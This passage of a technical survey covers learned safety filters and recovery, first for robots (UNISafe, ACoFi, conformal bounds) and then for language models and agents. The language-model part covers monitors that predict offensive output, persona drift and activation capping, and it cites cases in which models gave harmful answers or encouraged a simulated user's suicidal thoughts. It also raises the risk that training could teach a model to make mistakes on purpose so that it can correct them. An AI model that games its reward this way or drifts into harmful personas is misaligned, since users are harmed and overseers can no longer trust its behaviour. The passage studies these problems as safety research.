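average of max{0, δ − l(z)} over safe examples + average of max{0, δ + l(z)} over failures,

where l(z) is its score and δ is a small positive number. With δ = 0.1, a safe example that scores 0.04 adds 0.06 to the error, but one that scores 0.1 or more adds nothing. The training therefore rewards only the correct sign and a minimum distance from zero. Two training runs could produce classifiers that agree on every failure and still give very different scores to the same safe image.

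The value function inherits this scale. The threshold was 0.4 for the blocks and 0.3 for the Skittles, but the filter was not necessarily more cautious with the blocks. In TAIL-Safe, the hill around successful actions is meant to change the size of Q, because the recovery search needs a steep slope. Q can also be negative, so it is not a probability, and its size should not be read as a chance of success. Ahmed and Begum report a calibration error of 0.37 and call it reasonable, but for a probability this would be an average error of 37 percentage points.

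The critic in Recovery RL comes closer to having a unit, because without discounting it estimates a probability. The shield's tolerance is also a probability. For the others, an engineer can add a unit afterwards by testing the robot at different monitor values and recording how large a push it survives or how many seconds it takes to fail. Grushin and colleagues did this for game-playing agents by converting the gap between action ratings into a number of random actions. The conversion would need a set of failures that were not used to train the monitor.

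## Whether learned margins hold when conditions change

A filter that learns its margin inside a world model depends on the model's predictions, which are least reliable where the model had little data. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a simulated car must stay out of two zones, one of which the recorded drives never entered. When the world model predicted a drive into that zone, the predicted car jumped to a safe place outside it.

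The safety value function learns from such predictions, and because it uses the value of the best action, optimistic errors affect it more than pessimistic ones. Suppose all three actions in a state lead to a crash, with a true value of −1, but the model wrongly predicts +2 for one of them. The margin rises, and the state looks recoverable. If all three actions are safe and the model wrongly predicts a crash for one, the margin often stays the same, because the best action is still one of the other two.

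Recordings also tend to be scarce near failures, because people avoid causing failures. The learned margin is therefore most likely to be too high when the agent is close to failing, which is when it most needs an accurate margin.

### Treating the training data as a boundary

An early remedy was to keep the agent close to its data. Kang (2022), in *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift*, explains the Lyapunov density model, which Kang's team presented the same year. An ordinary density model estimates how common each combination of state and action is in the training data. An agent that only avoids rare combinations at the next step may still reach a state from which every path leads out of the data. The Lyapunov density model therefore looks ahead:

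G(s, a) = max{ −log P(s, a), minₐ′ G(s′, a′) },

where P is the density and s′ is the state that follows. A high G means that the agent will have to pass through a sparsely covered region, whatever it does next. This is the safety Bellman equation with the signs reversed and log P as the margin function.

For example, suppose an action has a density of 0.2, but everything that can follow it has a density of 0.01. The action's −log P is 1.6, while G is 4.6. A cutoff density of 0.05 corresponds to 3.0, so the ordinary density model would allow the action and the Lyapunov density model would block it.

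A simulated hopping robot exploited errors in its learned model and fell over when the cutoff was low, stood still when it was high, and hopped to its target when it was in between. Kang reports that the Lyapunov density model performed better than an ordinary density model in several tasks, but notes that it is itself learned and can make errors outside its training data.

Familiar states can also be unsafe, for example when the recordings contain many crashes. On the wet road in the first section, the density would have stayed high even after the car could no longer stop.

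### Counting unfamiliar predictions as failures

Seo and colleagues keep the latent safety filter but add a second kind of failure. Their method, UNISafe, works as follows:

1. Train an ensemble of five or ten small networks to predict the next latent state from the present one and an action. They learn from the same data but start from different random weights.
2. Measure how much their predictions disagree.
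3. Use held-out recordings to set a threshold for this disagreement.
4. Count every predicted step above the threshold as a failure, then learn the safety value function and the backup policy as before.

Where data are plentiful, the networks tend to learn the same answer. Where data are scarce, their answers differ, so disagreement can serve as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that comes from lack of data. Each network also predicts how much the outcome varies by chance. UNISafe removes this part by taking the entropy of the pooled prediction and subtracting the average entropy of the individual ones. For two networks that predict bell curves of equal width σ, with centres a distance d apart, the result is

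u = ln( 2 / (1 + exp(−d²/4σ²)) ).

If the centres coincide, u is zero no matter how wide the curves are. If they are 4σ apart, u is about 0.68, close to its maximum of 0.69. But u is also zero when both networks make the same wrong prediction.

The new margin function is min{ l(z), κ(ε − u) }, where l is the failure classifier's score, u is the disagreement, ε is the threshold and κ is a positive constant. It is negative if the classifier detects a failure or the disagreement exceeds ε. Since the value function is the lowest margin along a path, the filter also avoids states from which an unfamiliar step is inevitable.

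UNISafe can also stop the robot when the backup policy's action exceeds the threshold. In a task based on the game Jenga, changing the target block's colour did not trigger a stop, but larger visual changes did. Stopping is reasonable for an arm at a table but could be dangerous for a car on a motorway.

### What the conformal threshold guarantees

Seo and colleagues set the threshold with conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to bound how often new data of the same kind will exceed a limit. For one task, they held out 100 recorded runs. In each run, they found the level that disagreement stayed below in 95% of the steps. They used the 96th smallest of these 100 levels as the threshold.

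If the old and new runs are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change any of the probabilities, the new run's level is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined order. The chance that it lies within the threshold is therefore at least 96/101, or just over 95%. This holds even if the ensemble is inaccurate.

This guarantees that in at least 95% of familiar runs, at least 95% of the steps will count as familiar. It limits false alarms but sets no minimum on how many unfamiliar steps will raise an alarm, since an infinitely high threshold would satisfy the guarantee without ever raising one.

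Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee covers only familiar data, but they conclude that a step above the threshold can reliably count as unfamiliar because such steps are rare in familiar runs. This does not follow, because unfamiliar steps may be even rarer, as unsafe states were in the TAIL-Safe example. If 1% of steps are unfamiliar and all of them exceed the threshold, along with 5% of familiar steps, only about one in six steps above the threshold is unfamiliar. No threshold can be guaranteed to catch unfamiliar steps without some assumption about how the ensemble behaves on them.

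### What UNISafe prevented

In the main simulated test, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three while keeping the top block on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues tested a task policy trained with DreamerV3 and another trained to imitate safe demonstrations. They tested both with ordinary blocks and with blocks that varied in size, weight and friction. In the table, "original filter" means the latent safety filter without the ensemble.

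| Policy and blocks | Failed, no filter | Failed, original filter | Failed, UNISafe | Unfinished, no filter | Unfinished, UNISafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, ordinary | 41% | 30% | 20% | 1% | 8% |
| DreamerV3, varied | 52% | 49% | 22% | 0% | 14% |
| Imitation, ordinary | 44% | 51% | 15% | 4% | 28% |
| Imitation, varied | 58% | 62% | 31% | 25% | 31% |

UNISafe cut failures by about half or more in every row and raised the share of successful runs each time, but it also left more runs unfinished. The original filter slightly increased the imitation policy's failures, so a filter with an overconfident margin can be worse than none. With DreamerV3 and ordinary blocks, a cruder version of UNISafe that did not separate uncertainty due to lack of data from uncertainty due to chance failed in 18% of runs and left 28% unfinished, compared with 20% and 8% for the full method. Separating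 the two kinds of uncertainty therefore helped the arm finish its task more than it prevented failures.

In a test with a simulated car, the researchers compared the filters with an exact grid calculation. The training data were 1,000 expert drives that avoided every unrecoverable state and 50 random drives. The original filter classified 30% of the unrecoverable states as safe, and UNISafe 5%. From 181 difficult but recoverable starting states, the backup policy kept the car safe 63% of the time without the ensemble and 82% with it. Across all of the roughly 10,000 recoverable starts, it kept the car safe 98% of the time without the ensemble and 97% with it, so the ensemble helped mainly near the boundary. With 500 random drives instead of 50, the two filters were equally accurate, because better coverage of the dangerous region made the ensemble unnecessary.

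The car experiment also needed an exception, because a car avoiding the obstacle might enter unfamiliar but harmless space outside the mapped area. The researchers used the car's true position to switch off the penalty there. A robot in use usually lacks the information to identify which unfamiliar places are harmless.

The most impressive result comes from a real robot arm playing Jenga. Seo and colleagues trained the world model on 720 recordings, 90 of which contained failures, and replayed 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse. The tower collapsed again in 82% of the replays with the original filter and in 8% with UNISafe. Because all the replayed sequences had ended in failure, the test doesn't measure how often UNISafe would spoil a run that would have succeeded.

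### When the whole ensemble is wrong

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal tested a change that leaves the inputs familiar. They trained a world model on 1,500 simulated drives, then added a slippery zone where the car moved at 1.5 times its normal speed. When a car turns at a fixed rate, the radius of its turn is proportional to its speed, so the radius also grew by half. The boundary of the unrecoverable states therefore moved further from the obstacle, as on the wet road.

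The ensemble's disagreement did not change noticeably when the car entered the zone. It stayed below UNISafe's threshold until the car hit the obstacle. Across positions and headings, the disagreement scores inside the zone looked the same as those outside.

All the networks had learned from drives in which the car covered the usual distance at each step, so they all predicted that distance again when given a similar latent state and steering command. Disagreement between the networks shows how firmly the training data determine a prediction, but not whether the prediction still holds. Cao and Bansal call the ensemble "confidently wrong" because the networks agreed on a prediction that was no longer correct.

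Disagreement can also disappear during a long prediction. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the type of world model that Dreamer and UNISafe use, on four simulated control tasks. They predicted 50 steps ahead from familiar and unfamiliar states, without new observations, then replayed the predicted actions in the simulator to see where the body really went.

When predictions started from unfamiliar states, disagreement was high at first but soon fell to its usual level, even as the predicted body positions moved further from the true ones. The predictions seemed to drift back to parts of the latent space that the training data covered well, as when the car jumped to safety. The world models also overestimated the rewards in these predictions. An ensemble that predicted measured positions and speeds instead became unstable outside its data, but its disagreement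 stayed high, so its failure was much easier to notice.

Disagreement may have fallen partly because Berger and colleagues chose the starting states where it was highest, and extreme measurements tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. They also saw the drift in two-dimensional projections of the latent space, and they present it as an observation rather than a definitive finding. But neither objection explains the results from familiar states, where errors accumulated while disagreement stayed low.

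Berger and colleagues did not test a safety filter. The problem may be smaller than it appears for UNISafe, because it marks the whole path as a failure if disagreement exceeds the threshold at any step, even if disagreement later falls. The drift does harm when disagreement at the first unfamiliar step stays just below the threshold, because later steps may then look familiar too.

### Adjusting the margin during use

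A filter can also correct itself as it goes along. Adaptive conformal inference predicts a range for the next error, then checks whether the error fell inside it. Misses widen the range and hits narrow it. The range covers a share 1 − αₜ of the past errors, and after each step

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − missₜ),

where α is the target rate of misses, λ sets the speed of adjustment, and missₜ is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.04 and each hit raises it by 0.01. These changes balance when one step in five is a miss. If too many misses occur, the range eventually becomes infinite and the next error cannot fall outside it. The long-run rate of misses is therefore close to α for any sequence of data, exchangeable or not.

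Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, apply adaptive conformal inference to the safety value. Their method, ACoFi, predicts the value Q of an action and recalculates it as R after the next observation. The error is max{Q − R, 0}, so only overestimates count. As these errors grow, the filter requires a higher predicted value before it lets the task policy act. If the prediction range is infinite, the filter switches to the backup policy.

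In one simulation, a car had to reach goals among obstacles using camera images. It spent an average of 140 out of 1,000 steps in states with a negative safety value when the filter used a fixed threshold, compared with 20 under ACoFi at α = 0.1. Both filters greatly reduced the number of goals the car reached per run, from 5.92 without a filter to 1.16 with the fixed threshold and 0.80 with ACoFi.

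Those 140 and 20 steps are unsafe according to the learned value function, and Huriot and colleagues do not report collisions in this comparison. The guarantee also depends on the learned value function. In the long run, the task policy's action leads to a learned value below the chosen level on at most a share α of steps. If the value function is wrong, the car can satisfy this guarantee and still crash, so Huriot and colleagues call it a soft safety guarantee.

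This weakness appeared when Cao and Bansal ran ACoFi in the slippery zone, where the error stayed at zero for several steps and the car later collided. If ACoFi predicts a value of 0.8 and calculates 0.9 after the next observation, the error is zero because the estimate has gone up, so the filter becomes no more cautious even if the true value is −0.1. Q and R come from the same value function, trained on the same wrong world model, so their agreement is poor evidence that either is right.

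Cao and Bansal instead compare the world model's prediction with the next observation:

1. The world model predicts the next latent state.
2. After the next camera image arrives, the encoder calculates the latent state again. The distance between the two is the prediction error.
3. Adaptive conformal inference turns the recorded errors into a radius, up to a maximum set from calibration runs.
4. Before the next action, the filter searches within that radius of the new prediction for the latent state with the lowest safety value. It uses this value in place of the usual one.

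When the car entered the slippery zone, the prediction error rose sharply and the radius grew. The filter intervened earlier, and the car avoided the obstacle. At the start of a run, before any prediction errors are available, the filter uses the maximum radius, which makes it most conservative.

This method can react only to errors that the agent's current actions reveal. In the slippery zone, the extra speed shows up in the next image. On the wet road, the radius would stay small until the car braked. The encoder also uses the prediction to calculate the new latent state, which could hide part of the error. The value function still comes from the old world model. The search finds the worst value nearby, but it doesn't recalculate how wide a turn the faster car needs.

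### Failures prevented and tasks left unfinished

Cao and Bansal next simulated an arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The training data were 3,000 scripted runs, of which 1,286 failed. To create a mismatch, they changed the time covered by one prediction step from 0.1 seconds to 0.2 or 0.05, or delayed the images by two or four steps.

Without an added mismatch, their method had the fewest failures and a success rate similar to the others. With a mismatch, it had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than ACoFi or the original filter. UNISafe had the fewest failures under these mismatches but often left the task unfinished. Its measure of ensemble disagreement, which had missed the slippery zone, was now so sensitive that the backup policy kept taking over, and the arm stalled in states that the filter classified as unfamiliar. Cao and Bansal suspect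 that the more complicated images and contacts caused the extra disagreement.

One argument for giving failures more weight than unfinished runs is that failures are irreversible, while an arm that has not finished can continue. How much more weight they get can determine which filter is better. Suppose one filter fails in 5% of runs and leaves 50% unfinished, while another fails in 10% and leaves 20% unfinished. The first is preferable only if a failure is more than six times as bad as an unfinished run. That may well be true when the arm could drop a vase, but it probably isn't when it could drop a sponge.

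The comparison also used the same threshold of 0.15 for every filter. Separately trained value functions need not share a scale, so that threshold may have suited some filters better than others. For this reason, Seo and colleagues used 0.05 for UNISafe and 0.2 for the original filter in their Jenga replays.

The hardware test consisted of 480 runs in which a robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. Cao and Bansal compared four filters under three conditions. For each combination of filter and condition, they replayed 20 action sequences that had originally succeeded and 20 that had failed.

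- **Ordinary throws:** every filter rescued a substantial number of the runs that would have failed.
- **A sudden jerk of the dustpan:** UNISafe and the new method still rescued many runs, but ACoFi and the original filter rescued few.
- **Images delayed by ten steps, or two thirds of a second:** the best of the other filters rescued only half as many runs as the new method.

An old image can look normal, which may explain why the ensemble reacted so little to the delay. The results support using observed errors, but with only 20 failing sequences per condition, small differences between filters could be due to chance. Also, because the arm replayed fixed actions, the test could not show whether UNISafe would stall on real equipment as it had in simulation. The new method took about 40 milliseconds per step, within the 67 available to the robot, while the others took 17 to 18.

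### A worked coverage bound

Cao and Bansal also prove a limit on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. This can happen in two ways, because the radius is the smaller of the adaptive radius and the fixed maximum. Over T steps, the share of errors beyond the adaptive radius is at most

α + (max{α, 1 − α} + λ) / (Tλ).

If the new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, the share beyond the fixed maximum is at most a given tolerance with a given probability, both chosen by the designer. Adding the two shares gives the bound.

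On the real arm, α was 0.2, λ was 0.05 and the tolerance was 0.25. At 15 steps per second, 100 steps take about seven seconds, and the bound is

0.2 + 0.25 + 0.85 / (100 × 0.05) = 0.62.

The prediction error may therefore exceed the radius in up to 62% of the steps. This bound holds with a probability of at least 75%, so it may fail in up to one run in four. For runs of 30 steps or fewer, about two seconds, the bound is above 100% and gives no information. It never falls below 45%, however long the run. The simulated arm had a tolerance of 0.1 and a probability of 95%, which gives a tighter bound of 47% after 100 steps.

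The bound also doesn't restrict when the misses happen. All 62 could occur in a row over four seconds, which is long enough for the arm to throw the tomato on the floor. But a miss doesn't necessarily cause a failure, and the actual share of misses may be much lower than the bound allows. An action can also be unsafe after a hit, because the value function may be wrong for every latent state within the radius. The experiments are much better evidence for this method than the theorem is.

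### How recovery changes the data

The fixed maximum on the real arm came from 30 calibration runs. If these contain no recovery actions, the filter itself can make new runs differ from them. For example, the calibration runs might show only arms reaching towards a shelf, while in use the filter makes the arm draw back from the vase. The world model may predict this movement badly, and its errors may then exceed the fixed maximum more often than the calibration suggested, when the arm is closest to failure. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that recovery can violate exchangeability in this way, and UNISafe's threshold also assumes exchangeability.

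Adaptive conformal inference doesn't need this assumption, so its part of the bound, 0.2 + 0.17 = 0.37 after 100 steps, would still hold if the radius had no maximum. But a very large radius would include latent states that don't correspond to any physical state, and the filter could intervene constantly.

Adding recovery actions to the calibration set helps, but it creates a loop. The engineer runs the filter, records its interventions and calculates a new maximum, which then affects when the filter intervenes in the next runs. The value function has a similar problem. Huriot and colleagues trained one for the goal-reaching car on recordings of the task policy alone, and found that it made errors when the filtered policy led the car to different states.

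An engineer can get a valid measurement by fixing every setting of the filter, making new runs with it switched on, and counting how often the error exceeds the maximum. Those runs include the filter's own recovery actions. The measured rate applies to that filter as long as the task, the robot and its surroundings stay the same.

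## Language models: returning to good behaviour after an error or drift

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It chooses each token by processing the context, which is all the text so far, including its own earlier answers. Each layer of its network turns this text into lists of numbers called activations. The model's weights stay fixed during use, so the context determines the activations, and either can serve as the model's state. The activations may also help predict what the model will write next.

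Suppose a model writes that the capital of Australia is Sydney, but it hasn't changed anything outside the text, such as by sending an email or deleting a file, and nobody has acted on its answer. The model can still add that this is wrong and that the capital is Canberra. If only the final answer counts, almost every context lies in the viability kernel, at least until the model runs out of space. If any false sentence counts as a failure, the model has already failed. The kernel is of little practical use under either definition, and the important question is whether this model will write the correction if left to itself.

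The model can only add text, so it cannot return to an earlier context. An operator can restore that context by deleting the bad answer, which gives the next token the same probabilities it had before the error.

### Predicting offensive text before it appears

Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, applied the safety value function to text. Their method, BRT-Align, treats an answer as a path through a space of states. The exact state includes stored results for every token so far, so it grows with each new token. To keep the state a fixed size, they use only the latest token's activations at layer 20.

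The margin function comes from a classifier for offensive language, trained on about 58 million tweets. If the classifier gives the text so far a probability c of being offensive, the margin is 0.5 − c. A second network learns to predict from the activations the lowest value this margin will reach before the answer ends. One version learns with the discounted equation, and a simpler one learns only from the margin of the finished answer.

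Karnik and Bansal describe a harmful answer as inevitable once the value is zero or below. They calculate the value without any intervention and with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable token, so each text has only one possible continuation. In ordinary use, models often choose tokens partly at random, and the same opening can end well or badly.

For Llama2-7b, the discounted version flagged 98% of the answers that ended up offensive and 25% of the others. On one test set, about 14% of this model's answers were offensive. At the same detection rates, 1,000 answers from that set would produce about 139 correct alarms and 215 false ones, so about six in ten alarms would interrupt a harmless answer.

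Karnik and Bansal claim 7 to 10 tokens of warning, but their table gives the position of the first flag, not its distance from the first offensive word, so it is less clear how early the warning comes. A flag at token 10 gives eight tokens of warning if the insult comes at token 18, and none if it comes at token 10. A monitor that flagged every answer at the first token would get the best possible score for position. A provider could also get ten tokens of warning without predicting anything, by checking the text as it is generated and displaying it ten tokens late.

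BRT-Align can also steer the model. It tries small random changes to the activations when the value falls to a threshold, and applies the change with the highest predicted value. The table shows the discounted version's results on prompts that had led to offensive answers without steering.

| Model | Average position of the first flag | Offensive answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | token 7.8 | 85% |
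| Llama2-7b | token 10.2 | 73% |
| Ministral-8B | token 11.8 | 69% |
| Falcon-7B | token 7.4 | 54% |
| gpt-oss-20b | token 12.3 | 67% |

The classifier used to judge these corrections also supplied the training signal, so some corrections may only exploit its mistakes. It checks for offensive language, so polite instructions for something dangerous could pass as safe. In one example, steering replaced a disturbing passage with an inoffensive question about being in the shoes of a snowstorm, which makes little sense.

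As with TAIL-Safe, the successful corrections show that the value is an estimate of where this model will fail if nobody intervenes, not of which states are unrecoverable. Its size is a difference in the classifier's probability and doesn't measure how many more tokens or errors the model can produce and still recover.

### Errors that lead to more errors

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested models on a task that needs no planning. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. At every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total.

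Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, was nearly perfect on the first turn, but fewer than half of its runs were free of errors after 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, a model would still have a 50% chance of an error-free run after about 69 turns.

Sinha and colleagues also measured the accuracy of each turn separately. If the total should be 40 but the model wrote 45, and the next number is 10, then 55 counts as correct. An old error therefore doesn't make later turns wrong, but accuracy per turn still fell as the conversation went on. The growing length of the context or the errors in it could explain this.

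To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With no errors in the history, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were still almost perfect. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, and it fell no less in larger models. This may be because models learn to predict likely continuations, and after many wrong totals, another wrong total is likely.

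This experiment measures a fall in accuracy, which need not lead to a point of no return. Suppose the chance of an error is 2% after a clean history and rises by half a percentage point for each percentage point of errors in the context. If a bad stretch raises the share of errors to 30%, the chance of another error is 17%. The share then falls and settles near 4%, so the model recovers most of its accuracy without help. If the chance of another error were 50% at a 30% share, the share would keep growing. A point of no return exists only if the chance of a new error rises above the share of errors already in the context. Sinha and colleagues did not look for such a crossing, although their test could reveal one.

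Models trained to reason at length before answering did not become less accurate after earlier errors. With this "thinking" mode switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. Their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Asking models to check their earlier work helped less. Some ran out of space sooner, and others made new mistakes while checking.

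Keeping only the most recent turns in the context also improved accuracy. This suits a running total, because the model needs only the latest total from earlier turns, but it would not suit a task that depends on an instruction from fifty turns ago. Having the model write out its count may also help. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that a counter did not slip when the model wrote it out explicitly, whereas an implicit counter had slipped in related work.

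Sinha and colleagues also read records of failed runs from three more realistic benchmarks. They judged that about 20% of the failures in GAIA, 48% in ALFWorld and 33% in WebShop looked similar, for example because an agent kept repeating an earlier mistake. These estimates are weaker evidence than the results from injecting errors, because an agent may repeat a mistake because it doesn't know what else to do.

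### Losing the thread over several turns

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested how 15 models are affected when users explain what they want a little at a time, as people often do. They split each of 600 complete instructions, for tasks such as writing code and solving sums, into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. In one task, the user first asks how long a boy needs to get ready for a snowball fight, and later reveals how many snowballs he wants, how fast he makes them and how fast they melt. Each conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the user had nothing left to reveal.

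Across more than 200,000 simulated conversations, the models scored an average of 39% lower when the instruction arrived in pieces over several messages than when they received it complete. When all the pieces came in a single message, they kept 95% of the complete-instruction score, so dividing the instruction into pieces caused little of the loss. The models often filled in missing details with assumptions, offered a full solution too early, and then kept parts of it after the user had supplied the facts.

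The average does not show how much the outcomes varied. Laban and Hayashi ran each case ten times and compared the best and worst results. Over several turns, the best results fell by only 16%, but the gap between best and worst more than doubled. The same model could therefore often still complete the task, but much less reliably.

Laban and Hayashi's follow-up suggests a milder conclusion than their claim that models which take a wrong turn "get lost and do not recover". In four of the tasks, they added a last message that repeated everything the user had revealed.

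| Model | Complete instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per turn | One piece per turn, then a recap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 |

The recap recovered about half of GPT-4o's loss, though some of the gain may come from the extra attempt. The table also allows a comparison that Laban and Hayashi don't emphasise. In the second and fourth columns of scores, the model has received the same information, but only one context also contains the earlier conversation. GPT-4o scores 90.9 without that conversation and 76.6 with it. A user can therefore expect to reverse most of the loss by copying all the facts into a new conversation.

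The two reasoning models here, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, declined about as much as the others, whereas Qwen3's thinking mode had protected it from wrong totals. A wrong total is easy to distinguish from the user's words, but an assumption buried in a long answer can look like something the user asked for. The reasoning models' answers were 33% longer on average.

Later tests showed similar declines in other settings. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found one on questions that require several facts, whether or not the model could look up documents. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's average score fell from 75 on the first question to 59 on the next. GPT-5 and GPT-4o then levelled off, but a Llama model kept falling. The later questions may have been harder, and the number of conversations shrank from 238 to 40, so even a steady decline doesn't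 show that the model had become unable to recover.

### Blanking the model's earlier answers

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the split-instruction test with five models, including newer ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the loss was 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.164 for Grok 4.5, compared with 0.193 for the older GPT-4o, so the problem is smaller in these newer models but hasn't disappeared. These figures can't be compared with Laban and Hayashi's, because Li and colleagues scored only the last answer and removed most of the randomness from the models' outputs.

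They then tested whether the failures were reversible. They kept the user's messages, replaced each of the model's earlier answers with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. On tasks with a clear pass or fail, 303 of the 595 failed conversations (51%) now succeeded, but 195 of the 1,329 successful ones (15%) now failed. The overall success rate rose from 69% to 75%.

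In a subset of 264 conversations, Li and colleagues repeated the neutral word until each replacement was as long as the original answer. The average gain was almost identical, so the improvement did not come from having less text to process. Removing everything helped with calls to other software but harmed coding, where an earlier draft may contain work worth keeping. It also made DeepSeek V3.2 worse on average.

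In another experiment, Li and colleagues took failed conversations about tasks in which the model had succeeded when given the complete instruction. They blanked one answer at a time and let the model rewrite everything it had said afterwards. In 76 of 157 pass-or-fail cases (48%), at least one such change turned the failure into a success.

This is the most direct evidence here that a conversation heading for failure can often return to success. But 48% may overstate the effect of the edits, because each conversation offered about six chances to succeed. If rerunning a conversation without an edit reversed its result 5% of the time, six attempts would produce at least one reversal in 26% of cases. When Li and colleagues repeated 60 of the most influential edits twice, only 43 had the same kind of effect all three times. Rerunning the conversations without edits would show how many of the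 reversals were due to chance.

An operator also has to know which answer to remove, and Li and colleagues could identify it only after trying the alternatives. Neither an answer's position nor its distance from the end was a good predictor. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a survey of agent failures, describes a "no-recovery bottleneck" in which agents have trouble detecting an early mistake and going back. Li and colleagues' results fit this description, since many failures were reversible, but only with outside help.

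Regularly clearing the context avoids the search. *You don't need long context* (2026) reports that frontier models lose little or no accuracy on long tasks when software frequently condenses the history. Short contexts are therefore a practical precaution, but a summary can carry a mistake forward as easily as the original text, and the experiments did not test recovery from mistakes.

### Drift in the activations

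Some changes in a model's behaviour are harder to mark as right or wrong, such as a gradual slip from helpful assistant into another character. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this drift in the activations of three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They asked each model to play up to 275 roles, such as a ghost or a consultant, and averaged the activations. They then subtracted this average from the average for the model's normal answers. The result is a direction in activation space, and a model's position along it shows how closely it resembles its usual self.

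Lu and colleagues had other models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to normal when they helped with coding and writing. They drifted furthest when the user described emotional problems or pressed them about their own consciousness.

The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous turn. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on its previous position. If so, a change of subject should bring the model back. However, the simulated user's messages also depended on the conversation so far, so a late message may reflect some of that history. A stronger test would be to insert the same message into different conversations and compare the model's positions afterwards.

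In one case, Qwen's activations returned to normal before its behaviour fully did. The first message told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, which moved its activations far from their normal range, and it answered several unethical requests. Ordinary questions, such as how a hobby investor should do research, then brought the activations back into the normal range. When the user next asked about getting a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the runs. Without a role to play, the three models had given harmful answers to only 0.5% to 4.5% of a set of harmful questions. Qwen's behaviour may not have fully recovered because the instruction to play the broker was still in the context.

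Distance along this direction is also a poor measure of danger. Angel and demon personas are about equally far from the assistant persona, but the demon gives more harmful answers. A model's position along the direction resembles a rough margin function for the present moment, but it doesn't predict where the conversation will go or identify a point beyond which the model cannot return.

Lu and colleagues also prevented drift by setting a minimum for the position, a method they call activation capping. If the minimum is 5, the method raises a position of 3 by 2 in the direction of the assistant and leaves a position of 8 unchanged. Capping several layers at once cut harmful answers to role-playing prompts by nearly 60% in two of the models, without lowering their overall performance on four tests of ability. Lu and colleagues chose the best settings using the same kinds of prompts and tests,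 so the benefit may be smaller elsewhere.

They then replayed conversations that had gone wrong. In one, Llama had ended up encouraging a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. With capping, it recognised the user's distress and suggested contacting other people. The replay used the user's original messages, so it could not show how a real person would have responded to the better answers.

### Training a model to retract a bad start

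Steering and capping need access to the activations while the model runs. Developers can instead train the model to recover by itself. Ordinary training examples often contain answers that are good throughout, so they give the model little practice at recovering from a bad opening. Developers can add examples that begin with a harmful or mistaken passage and then return to good behaviour. If the training signal covers only the text after that change, the model learns to recover from such passages without also learning to produce them.

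Reinforcement learning can use the model's own mistakes for the same purpose. The model tries a task, and training rewards it for reaching a correct result even after a poor start. Sinha and colleagues trace the general idea to a 2015 proposal by Ranzato and others, and note that later work applies it to self-correction. However, if a corrected mistake earns more reward than a good first answer, the model may learn to make mistakes so that it can correct them.

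In a different design, the model can output a special token that makes the surrounding software delete the draft and start again. Suppose 10% of drafts go wrong and the model retracts 80% of those, but never retracts a good one. Each attempt then has a 90% chance of producing a good answer, a 2% chance of a bad one, and an 8% chance of another try. The final share of bad answers is 2/92, or about 2%. Starting again helps much less when the prompt itself causes the problem. If a prompt makes 90% of drafts go wrong, the same calculation gives 18/28, or about 64%.

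Deleting a harmful draft works only before anyone has read it. A written correction can still help afterwards, but it leaves the harmful text in the context, where it may affect what the model writes next.

A tester could measure how far into a harmful answer such a model can still recover by starting it from harmful openings of 5, 10, 20 and 40 tokens and recording how often it does. If it recovered in 95% of runs after 20 tokens but only 60% after 40, its margin at a required recovery rate of 95% would be at least 20 tokens for openings of that kind. This is equivalent to measuring the largest push from which a walking robot reliably recovers. It would also express the margin in tokens, while the classifier's score and the position along the assistant direction have no such unit.

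## Software agents: avoiding and undoing harmful actions

A software agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to run commands, edit files, buy things or send messages. When it makes a mistake, an operator may need to repair both its context and the environment it has changed. Suppose an agent deletes a folder that a program needs. If the operator only removes that step from the context, the agent has no record of the mistake, but the folder is still missing. If the operator only restores the folder, the agent still has a record of the deletion and may build an unnecessary replacement.

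Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, point out that an agent's context is only data, so software can always cut it back to an earlier point. How much of the environment the software can restore depends on what the agent has already done. Developers can therefore try to prevent harmful actions or keep a way to undo them.

### A margin measured in money

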